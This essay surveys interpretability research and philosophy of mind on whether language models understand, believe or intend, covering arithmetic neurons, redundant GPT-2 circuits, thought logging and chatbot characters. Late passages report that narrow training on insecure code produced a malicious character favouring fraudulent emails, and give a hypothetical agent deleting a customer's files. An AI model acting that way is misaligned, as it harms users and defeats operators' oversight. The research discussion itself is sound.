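The neurons form groups, and each group records the sum as an angle on a circle of a different length. On a circle of length 10, for example, 14 is at the same place as 4. The table shows where 14 falls on four of the circles and which other sums, up to 24, fall at the same place.

| Length of circle | Angle for 14 | Other sums at the same angle |
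|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | all other even numbers |
| 5 | 288° | 4, 9, 19, 24 |
| 10 | 144° | 4, 24 |
| 20 | 252° | none |

The circle of length 20 would be enough by itself if the model could read it precisely, but 14 and 15 are only 18 degrees apart on it. They are on opposite sides of the circle of length 2. When Feucht and colleagues switched off only the two neurons for odd and even sums, the model gave more probability to the months next to the right answer.

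Switching off all 28 neurons reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent. When the researchers kept them and switched off all the other neurons in that layer's block, accuracy was still 86 per cent. They also copied the relevant part of the model's state from one question to another. When they copied it from "6+8=" to a question about months, the model usually answered "February". When they copied it from the question about August to an ordinary sum, the model often answered 14.

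This technique also let Feucht and colleagues locate mistakes. The model often gets questions such as "twenty months after October" wrong. When they copied its state from questions it had got wrong into an ordinary sum, it produced the right total (30 in this example, since October is month 10) in 63 per cent of attempts. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total back to a month. The researchers do not know how the model makes this conversion, or whether other models work the same way.

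Such sharing may help to explain which models can apply what they have learned in one format to another. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) compares 13 models on sums written in digits and in English words. Median accuracy was 87.4 per cent with digits and 36.4 per cent with words. Models that used more of the same components for both formats tended to do better with words (correlation 0.75), although this doesn't prove that the sharing caused the better results.

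### Backup parts and alternative circuits

Language models can be hard to take apart cleanly because more than one part may be able to do the same job. GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, completes "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues found attention heads in it that copy the right name to the output. When they switched these heads off, others that had been largely inactive took over. Thomas McGrath and colleagues later called such compensation the hydra effect. Switching off a part can therefore make it seem less important than it is, because other parts make up for its loss.

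Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, argue that the problem goes further, because several circuits can be at work even when nobody has removed anything. They searched GPT-2 for a small set of connections that could choose the right name with all the others switched off, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections. Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's about 32,500 connections, chose the right name every time but shared only 96 connections. After twenty searches, 7,382 connections had appeared in at least one circuit and only 11 in all of them.

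If the circuits were random selections, we would not expect even one connection to appear in all twenty, but 11 do. These 11 alone give the right name more than 90 per cent of the time, and three of them alone do so 86.7 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues point out that cutting any one of the three in the intact model has almost no effect. But cutting any two reduces accuracy to about 31 per cent, which is worse than guessing between John and Mary.

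Whether the three connections are needed also depends on what we count as one task. Removing all three from the circuits already found reduced their average accuracy to 52.3 per cent, and new searches that excluded all three found no circuit with an accuracy above 80 per cent. But when the researchers separated sentences where John's name comes before Mary's from those where it comes after, they found small circuits for each pattern that worked well without the three connections.

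A simple example shows how so many circuits can exist. Suppose that ten connections each add 1 to the score for "Mary", and that the model answers "Mary" if the score is at least 3. Any three connections are enough, so there are 120 smallest circuits, and many pairs of them share no connection. Chen and colleagues prove a more general result, assuming that contributions roughly add up and that the right answer wins by a clear margin. Describing all ten connections and how they add up explains every experiment that anyone could do on the model in the example, so it would be misleading to say that it has 120 mechanisms. A model can therefore be completely explained by its parts even if it has no unique circuit, but a researcher who stops after finding one circuit doesn't have that explanation.

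The parts that researchers find also depend on how finely they divide the model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that, with one method, the circuits for any two tasks in the Gemma-2 models shared at least 62 per cent of their large components. The circuits for Boolean logic and for choosing between two names were identical. For circuits made of single neurons, the overlap was at most 19 per cent, except between two very similar tasks.

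Williams and colleagues think we should stop looking for one true decomposition and judge each decomposition by how well it helps us understand, predict and control the system. This seems right for the choice between components and neurons, which are compatible descriptions, like describing a bank by its departments or by its clerks. But it can't fully explain the GPT-2 results. All twenty circuits consist of the same type of connection, and they differ because the model has more than one way to get the answer.

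### Many voices and mistaken inferences

In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, the philosophers Queloz and Beckmann (2026) compare a language model to a jury that works in relays. Every morning a new panel (a layer) reads the notes (features) that earlier panels have left on a table (the residual stream) and adds its own. Some jurors are experts, while others judge witnesses by their manner. Nobody presides, but the jury has to deliver a single verdict on the last day.

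They conclude that a model's understanding is spread over parallel mechanisms of uneven quality, which they call polyphony. Sometimes several mechanisms have to work together, like the two paths for 36 + 59, and sometimes any one of several is enough, like the circuits in GPT-2. If they are right, several ways of judging understanding that work fairly well for people are unreliable for language models.

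The localisation fallacy, as Queloz and Beckmann call it, is to find a good circuit for a task and then conclude that the model lacks understanding whenever that circuit is inactive. The model may be using another circuit. The heuristic exclusion fallacy is to conclude that a model doesn't understand a task because it uses a crude shortcut. The estimate "somewhere near 92" is crude, but combined with the last digit it gives the exact answer.

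A model may also have the relevant understanding and still give a wrong answer. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a small model to predict the turns of taxis in Manhattan. It sometimes produced physically impossible routes, so they concluded that it had not recovered the real street map. Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague later found an accurate map in its internal states. But on unusual journeys, the model recorded the taxi's position too weakly and sometimes continued from the wrong intersection.

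Correct answers can also mislead us about a model's abilities. Leon Eshuijs and colleagues trained GPT-2 to decide whether film reviews were favourable. It did well, but partly because certain actors' names usually appeared in favourable reviews, and changing the name often reversed its classification. A model can also have one ability and lack a related one. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly explained that the first and third lines of an ABAB poem must rhyme. It then completed such a poem with "soft" where it needed a rhyme for "out". When asked, it correctly said that the two words do not rhyme.

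Queloz and Beckmann propose a definition of understanding that allows for all this. A model understands what it is doing in a given case if its output comes from "sound circuitry", meaning features, connections and circuits that match the structure of the subject closely enough for the task, activate correctly in that case, and control the output. The circuitry can differ from case to case. They also argue that people who rely on AI need the concept of understanding.

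Claims about understanding may be hard to refute if neither a wrong answer nor an idle circuit counts decisively against them, because a defender can always say that nobody has found the right circuit yet. The taxi model is a good reply to this worry because the researchers found both the map and the fault, but it was a small model with one task. For the largest models, Queloz and Beckmann accept that nobody can reconstruct the whole network, and they settle for partial evidence from inside it and tests on new cases.

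Most of the models in these studies are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Queloz and Beckmann treat the findings as proof of what such networks can contain, and give reasons to expect larger networks to form general procedures at least as well. They also note that developers increasingly publish evidence about features and circuits when they release new models. In the work on couplets, Gemma-3-27B had a working plan at the line break and a Llama model more than twice its size did not, so we can't infer from size alone which parts a model has.

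### Parts that matter only together

Ma and Rui looked for the attention heads that carry the rhyme to the line break in Gemma-3-27B. They replaced the output of one head at a time with its output from a couplet with a different rhyme, and no single head made a measurable difference. Replacing the three most promising heads together had almost no effect, but replacing five changed the rhyme in 46 per cent of attempts. In a stricter test of the same five heads, the rhyme changed in 57 per cent of attempts, about 90 per cent of the effect of replacing the model's whole state at that point.

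Someone who tested each head separately would conclude that none of them mattered. This is good evidence for organisational holism, and so is the finding that GPT-2 can lose any one of three connections but not two. Parts can also belong to several mechanisms at once. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers switched off attention heads until models made errors like those of people with either of two language disorders. Across the models, the sets of heads for the two disorders shared 517 heads, about three times as many as expected by chance.

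None of this supports the stronger form of holism, which holds that no account of the parts and their interactions could explain the whole. Ma and Rui found the five heads by looking at which ones attended most to the rhyming word, and could then describe what the heads did together. Lindsey and colleagues admit that describing faithfully what their model does, even with simple inputs, seems to require an overwhelmingly large graph. This is the practical difficulty that Simon described, and it leaves reduction possible in principle.

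Attitude holism is about what we must take into account when we ascribe a belief. The results don't settle it, but they count against one extreme version of it if features have contents and get them from their connections. The pre-eclampsia features depended on features for pregnancy and blood pressure. But in the Dallas example, inhibiting the features for Dallas weakened those for Texas and left those for naming a capital largely unchanged. This suggests that each feature depends on some others but not on all of them.

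None of these explanations requires a part that understands medicine, poetry or arithmetic. The 28 neurons in Llama help to add numbers without distinguishing a month from an hour, much as the counter in the reception desk program would treat a list of biscuits like a list of parcels. A defender of the whole-agent thesis can accept this, since the thesis is only about where to apply the word "understands". But applying the word to the whole model is not always convenient either. GPT-4o could state the rule for an ABAB poem and recognise a bad rhyme, but it still wrote a bad rhyme itself, so saying that it does or doesn't understand ABAB rhyme would not tell us what to expect from its next poem.

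## Whether artificial systems have beliefs and intentions of their own

Some philosophers would say that a system believes or wants something if we can predict its behaviour by assuming that it does, however its parts work. Others think the parts matter, but disagree about whether the right organisation is enough or the parts must also be biological. With an AI system, we also have to decide which thing has the belief, a question that seldom arises with people.

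### Beliefs that make behaviour predictable

Interpretationism is the view that a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them makes good sense of its behaviour. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) distinguish pure interpretationism, which requires only that we can interpret the system this way, from supplemented interpretationism, which adds a further condition. The pure version might imply that a thermometer has beliefs. Dennett avoids this by requiring that the ascription explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would.

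Interpretationists rely on attitude holism, because they look for a set of beliefs and desires that together make sense of what a system does. They also start from the behaviour of the whole system, and pure interpretationism places no conditions on the system's parts.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply this to language agents. A language agent is a language model inside a larger program, which stores the agent's observations, goals and plans as ordinary sentences. In 2023, Park and colleagues built several such agents for a simulated town called Smallville. For each agent, the language model scores how important each stored observation is, draws general conclusions from the observations and writes a plan for the day. One agent started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident, invited them and asked what activities they would like, then worked their answers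 into its plans.

These conversations need not share any wording, and little connects them except the goal of getting the party to happen. Bennett's test therefore also supports ascribing that goal.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the agents also have beliefs and desires according to several theories that set stricter requirements for their parts. According to Fodor, beliefs and desires are inner states that have content, cause behaviour and mostly fit the generalisations of everyday psychology. The stored sentences seem to meet all three conditions. They also seem to play the roles that Lewis's platitudes describe, since the programmers designed them to. A theory that defined the roles by the details of human psychology might exclude the agents, because they work differently from people.

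However, the stored sentences have these effects only because the language model reads them, much as Fodor's little man reads his pamphlet on tying shoes. Dividing the agent into a file and a model leaves nearly all of the intelligence in the model, so a reductionist still has to break the model down, as research on circuits has begun to do. A pure interpretationist can ascribe the goal without waiting for the results of that research.

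Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, find that it is useful to describe highly capable models as holding beliefs. In general, the more capable a model is, the better its inferred beliefs predict its outputs. To an interpretationist, this is direct evidence that such models have beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are more doubtful about desires, because a language model without the surrounding program may not have stable enough desires to count as an agent.

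### Puppets and companies

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest a further condition, that a system has beliefs and desires only if we can explain its behaviour without mentioning anyone else's mental states about that behaviour. This excludes marionettes. However complicated a marionette's behaviour, we would not credit it with beliefs, because we explain each movement by the puppeteer's thoughts about that movement. The condition also excludes characters in a novel, whose author decides what each of them would do, and companies. If Microsoft sues Google, a lawyer has to file the papers, and the lawyer has beliefs about what Microsoft is doing.

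Under this condition, whether a system has beliefs of its own depends partly on what its parts are like. If Ava's head were full of little men who discussed what Ava should do next, she would have no beliefs of her own. Dennett's competing neurons wouldn't deprive her of beliefs in this way, because they would want energy and have no views about Ava.

But the condition may exclude too much. If an AI assistant books a train because a user wants it to, the explanation of its behaviour includes the user's wish that it do so. The same is true of a soldier who follows an order, and soldiers have beliefs. Perhaps the condition should exclude only cases where another person decides every detail of the behaviour, as a puppeteer does and an officer doesn't.

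### The same behaviour from different parts

The philosopher Ned Block devised a thought experiment to show that behaviour is not enough for a mind. Pelczar's *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* describes a version in which a computer replaces someone's brain and controls the body by radio. Suppose this happens to Ava. The computer contains an enormous set of spreadsheets. At each moment, it finds the row whose first column matches the current state of her senses, moves her muscles as the second column specifies, and opens the sheet whose number is in the third. The sheets make her behave exactly as she would have with her own brain.

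Nobody could build this creature, which philosophers call Blockhead. If people could say any of 1,000 things at each turn of a conversation, ten turns would allow 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, different conversations, and the sheets would have to provide for all of them. But we can still ask whether Blockhead would have a mind. Pelczar's spectrum of views gives these answers:

| View | What a mind requires | Blockhead | A machine organised like a brain throughout |
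|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviourism | the right behaviour and dispositions | mind | mind |
| Input-output functionalism | a brain whose outputs depend on its inputs in the right way | mind | mind |
| Mainstream functionalism | the right organisation inside as well | no mind | mind |
| Organicism | the right biological processes as well | no mind | no mind |

Pelczar places Block at the organicist end and Blake Lemoine, a former Google engineer, at the other. In 2022 Lemoine concluded that Google's language model LaMDA was sentient, or able to feel. He said he decides whether something is a person by talking to it. Block replied that the only systems we are sure are sentient process information mainly by converting electrical signals into chemical ones and back, and he thought it foolish to assume that this doesn't matter.

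Pelczar takes Block to require such processing for any mind. But Block's reply was about sentience, so one could accept it and still think that a machine that feels nothing can have beliefs. On the organicist view, even a perfect copy of the brain's organisation would lack something if its parts worked differently from the brain's.

The best argument for caution about attributing beliefs to artificial systems is that the only clear cases of minds are biological, and we don't know which of their features matter. A critic can answer that everything we are sure is sentient also evolved on Earth, so we need a reason to single out the chemistry. One possible reason, which Pelczar attributes to Cao, is that only biological material can carry out the functions a mind needs. Engineers could test that by trying to build the functions in other materials. Block instead thinks biology contributes something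 besides its functions, but it is hard to see what that would be in the case of belief. A belief has to be about something and guide action, and neither seems to require chemical signals.

Language models are harder for mainstream functionalists to judge. A Blockhead is an imagined machine that finds all its answers in a lookup table. Llama doesn't work that way, since the same 28 neurons help with months, hours and ordinary sums, which would need separate entries in a table. But a model's organisation is also unlike a brain's, so functionalists have to say how brain-like it must be for the model to have beliefs and intentions. Pelczar defends a form of input-output functionalism, but he doubts that we can yet judge whether existing language models are cognitive agents.

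### A log of an AI system's attitudes

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes to work out an AI system's attitudes from its mechanisms. The proposal adapts radical interpretation, in which an interpreter tries to work out a stranger's attitudes. Davidson let the interpreter use only the stranger's behaviour, whereas Lewis allowed every physical fact about the stranger, including facts about the brain. Nobody has all those facts about a person, but developers have nearly all the corresponding facts about a neural network: its parameters, its activity on each input and its training history. Chalmers would add facts about the system's surroundings where the content of its states depends on them.

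The aim is what he calls thought logging, which means automatically recording a system's attitudes as they change. Part of a log for the delivery robot might be:

- Goal: the parcel is in Room 12 by noon.
- Judgement (probability 0.9): the lift will be busy at 11.30.
- Goal: leave at 11.15.

A log that listed only active concepts would not be enough, because "lift" and "busy" could be active whether the robot judged that the lift would be busy or that it wouldn't. The log also has to name the attitude, since a system that represents a war might be predicting it or have it as a goal. No log could be complete, because anything that believes the lift is busy arguably also believes that either the lift is busy or the moon is made of cheese, along with endless similar claims. Chalmers so suggests recording only the attitudes that are active at the time, or the most significant ones.

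To avoid disputes about whether AI systems have minds, Chalmers allows generalised attitudes that don't require a mind. A thermostat, for example, can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal of reaching 70. An entry in the log therefore does not show that the system believes or wants anything in the way Ava does. Chalmers thinks there are several notions of belief, and that disputes about which is the real one are partly verbal.

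Existing methods are far from producing a full log. In 2022, Meng and colleagues found which activity in the language model GPT-J mattered most for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers can change the network where that activity occurs and make it output "Rome" instead. The edited model also produces advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower".

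Feng and colleagues trained probes, small programs that read a network's activity, to detect names and countries and match them. This produced a list of entries such as "Greg lives in Italy." The method works only for kinds of fact that the researchers chose in advance, and it does not yet extend to goals. Some models also write out their reasoning, but this is an unreliable log because it often misdescribes what produced the answer.

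### Whether holism rules out a log

An attitude holist may object that we can't work out the robot's goals and expectations one at a time, because its early start fits more than one pairing of a goal with an expectation.

We can record beliefs and desires separately in the log even if we have to work them out together. Neither *x* + *y* = 10 nor *x* − *y* = 2 determines *x* or *y* alone, but together they give *x* = 6 and *y* = 4, which we can write on separate lines. Lewis thought that we have to solve for beliefs and desires together, but he proposed a format in which each entry gives one belief or desire, with its strength and the time. Looking inside the system also helps us distinguish states that produce the same behaviour. Two robots may both leave at 11.15, although one compares its expected arrival with a stored time of 12.00 and the other with 11.50.

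In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) raise the more serious problem of how to tell one attitude from another. They use Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it, which means treating it as good enough to act on. Suppose Ava walks to the corner shop on the assumption that it is open, but would phone first if it were an hour away. She may accept that the shop is open without believing it. A probe might find the same content whether she believed it or only accepted it, and either state would affect what she does. To distinguish them, we need to know whether the state changes with the evidence, as a belief should, or with what is at stake.

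Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers must study behaviour in many different situations, and that even perfect access to a model's internals might not be enough to tell what it desires. This seems right as advice about method. But a model's parameters determine how likely it is to give each response to any input. The facts that Chalmers allows therefore include what the model would do if the stakes were higher, even if researchers can discover this only by running it.

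Holism helps explain why some entries would mislead. Someone who believed that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would normally name Rome as the place to go to see it, and would also mention it when asked about towers in Rome. The edited GPT-J does only the first. An entry for that belief would lead a reader to expect both. A single entry is informative only if the system also has most of the other attitudes that usually go with the one listed.

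### Whether statistics are enough

Deflationists think we should not describe language models in mental terms at all. They argue that a description of the multiplications and other operations in the network covers everything a model does, without tempting us to expect of it what we would expect of a person. They can also explain why a model seems to have hopes and fears, since it learned from text written by people who had them. Khadangi (2026) makes this point about consciousness in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*. If a model writes that it feels uneasy about being erased, readers draw on their own experience of unease to make sense of the sentence.

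*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) grants that such explanations challenge the case for mental states but argues that they don't refute it. It holds that our everyday practice of ascribing beliefs and desires to language models gives us some reason to think the models have them, provided we understand these states in an undemanding way.

Queloz and Beckmann reply that we need mental concepts to decide whether to trust a model. If a doctor asks a model about a puzzling patient, a description of the multiplications it performs doesn't help her judge its answer, because such a description applies equally to a good diagnosis and a ridiculous one.

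The doctor could look at the model's past results instead, but an overall score doesn't show how reliable the model is for a particular patient. Two models could each get 950 out of 1,000 test cases right, with one making its mistakes evenly across all the cases and the other getting all 50 unusual cases wrong. For an unusual patient, the first would be right 95 per cent of the time and the second never would. The doctor could count only cases like this patient's, but to know which cases are alike she would need to know what causes the illness, which is what she is trying to find out.

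The doctor therefore has to ask how the model reached its answer. Is it sensitive to the causes of the disease, or only to words that often occur together? Would it still be right if the details changed? Do its diagnosis and its advice on treatment fit together? Queloz and Beckmann point out that philosophers have used the same questions to define understanding. If the doctor calls a good answer "structure-tracking pattern-matching" but draws the same conclusions from this as she would from "understanding", she is still using the concept of understanding under another name.

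A deflationist could accept this argument and add that no present model has beliefs and intentions of its own. The argument shows that we need to distinguish systems that have them from systems that don't, but we have to examine the models to see whether any do.

A similar argument applies to belief and intention. If an AI agent deletes a customer's files, the operator needs to know whether it mistook them for spare copies or was trying to free up space no matter what was lost. Correcting its information would help in the first case but not in the second. Any description that distinguishes the two cases will include something that works like a belief and something that works like a goal.

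Deflationists are right that a complete account of a system's parts need not contain mental words. This would make mental words unwarranted for the whole system only if two explanations of the same behaviour had to compete, and Boden gave good reason to doubt that they must.

### Which whole has the attitudes

Khadangi complains that people ask whether "the AI" thinks or feels before anyone has established what the AI is. A chatbot may consist of a network, a database, search tools and a program that coordinates them, and it may seem like a single thing mostly because of its interface.

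Suppose the reception desk now uses a language model to arrange deliveries. In one conversation it agrees to send the robot to Ava in Room 12 at noon, while in another it agrees to send the same robot to Ben in Room 14 at noon. If the trained network is the agent, it has two intentions that cannot both succeed.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the network or the hardware. He credits this entity with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) report his reasons in *Where is the Mind?*. The network is an abstract function that stays the same throughout a conversation and behaves very differently from one conversation to another. The hardware doesn't correspond to a single conversation, because computers in New York, Texas and California may each handle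 part of one, while a single processor handles many at once. On Chalmers's view, Ava and Ben have dealt with two different agents, neither of which is inconsistent.

Jonathan Birch thinks that no lasting agent is present even in one conversation. He holds that each step is a separate event, connected to the next only by the written record. Beckmann and Butlin object that the model also stores internal signals at each token and uses them later. At the 101st token, Llama 3 70B can draw on 64,000 such signals, 640 from each earlier token, and each signal consists of 128 numbers. Such signals carry a model's plan to end a line with "rabbit" from one word to the next.

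However, when a conversation moves to another computer, the same model usually rebuilds these signals from the written record. The record and the network together therefore determine what the signals contain, which is close to what Birch said. Beckmann and Butlin's own experiment is a better reply. They took a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had come to describe itself as conscious, and altered some of the stored signals by about 15 per cent without changing the text. They then asked ten times who it was. The altered model always said it was a language model, and the unaltered one always called itself a "ghost in the machine". The stored signals therefore affect what the model says next, even when the record stays the same.

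Beckmann and Butlin also disagree with Chalmers about conversations in which one model takes over from another. Chalmers counts a single agent throughout. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that there are two successive minds, because a model that took over mid-line would receive the words "His hunger" but not the first model's plan to write "rabbit", and might end the line with "habit".

### Characters and players

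Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, ascribe the beliefs to the character that a chatbot presents. They first consider two friends playing Dungeons & Dragons, Roberta as a Ruthless Queen and Callum as a bard. Callum can predict the Queen by ascribing desires to her, but he can do at least as well by thinking about Roberta, who wants to keep the game going and has ideas about how the Queen would behave. Roberta's psychology also explains what happens when they stop to argue about the rules. We can therefore explain the game using only the two players' minds, without ascribing separate minds to their characters.

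Keeling and Street argue that a chatbot's character has no player behind it, since several models may contribute to its answers and a trained network shows no coherent psychology outside such dialogues. They also argue that the user isn't simply imagining the character, because people can test their predictions about it. Two people who disagree about whether a chatbot will refuse a request can make the request and see. In the film *Cast Away*, by contrast, a stranded man called Chuck befriends a volleyball that he names Wilson. If his brother joined him on the island and they disagreed about what Wilson would do, nothing the ball did would settle it. Keeling and Street conclude that, if interpretationism is true, the chatbot's character plausibly has beliefs. They think it exists in the exchange between the user and the models, so it can persist when one model replaces another.

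The argument holds only if the network has no mind of its own. Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the word "rabbit" before its character writes it. If this state is the network's own intention, the character is like the Queen and is a puppet by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's condition. If the state is only a mechanism, the intention can belong to the character, just as Ava can intend to raise her hand even though neurons prepare the movement.

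Other findings help to distinguish pretence from a real change of attitude. Beckmann and Butlin report that when a model plays a historical figure such as Charles Darwin, the internal states that distinguish true statements from false ones stay largely the same. But training a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, can give it a generally malicious character, and this changes those states more broadly. Another internal state indicates how much a model favours a task. In the usual assistant, this state is strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a fraudulent email, but in the malicious character it is active for the fraudulent email. A log of the model's preferences would therefore have to include which character it was presenting.

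A model can also leave its usual character without further training. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B a role to play and asked whether it was a large language model. It said it was both a language model and an engineer. When they pushed its internal activity away from the assistant character, it denied being a language model. Beckmann and Butlin describe a similar effect in a conversation where Qwen 3 32B was gradually asked to focus on its own experience. They also report that once a conversation has made a model malicious, the model is difficult to steer back.

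This evidence gives some reason to doubt that a language agent's goals are as stable as the file that contains them. The sentence about the party may stay the same while the model that reads it changes character and acts on it differently. But the evidence comes from conversations with models, and an agent that rereads its goals every day might drift less.

Beckmann and Butlin leave open whether a change of character creates a new agent. Phineas Gage, a railway worker, had a very different personality after an iron rod went through his brain, but people usually regard him as the same man. Similarly, a model that changes character can still use what came earlier in the conversation. But if we identify agents by their coherent beliefs and values, each character is a better candidate for being an agent than the whole conversation is.

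### Tools and memory

None of these candidates can detect that Ava and Ben have booked the same robot, because each conversation is consistent on its own and the character has no access to one while taking part in the other. If the engineers add a shared diary and a filter that rejects overlapping deliveries, the system can detect and correct the conflict. The demand for consistency helped to explain why Ava's intentions belong to one agent. Applied here, it implies that the intention to send the robot to Room 12 belongs to the network together with its diary and filter.

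The diary also makes the plan more like an intention. Friedman and Duede report that, according to Williams, internal states such as the plan to write "rabbit" have some but not all features of intention. A plan for a line of verse is no longer useful once the line is finished, but a delivery entered in the diary can guide the system for days and rule out other bookings.

But if Ava mentions in her conversation that she will be in the library until noon, and the system doesn't record this in the diary, it can use the information when it answers her but not when it answers Ben. If anything believes that Ava is in the library, it is the virtual agent in her conversation, or the character she is talking to, not the larger system that intends to deliver her parcel.
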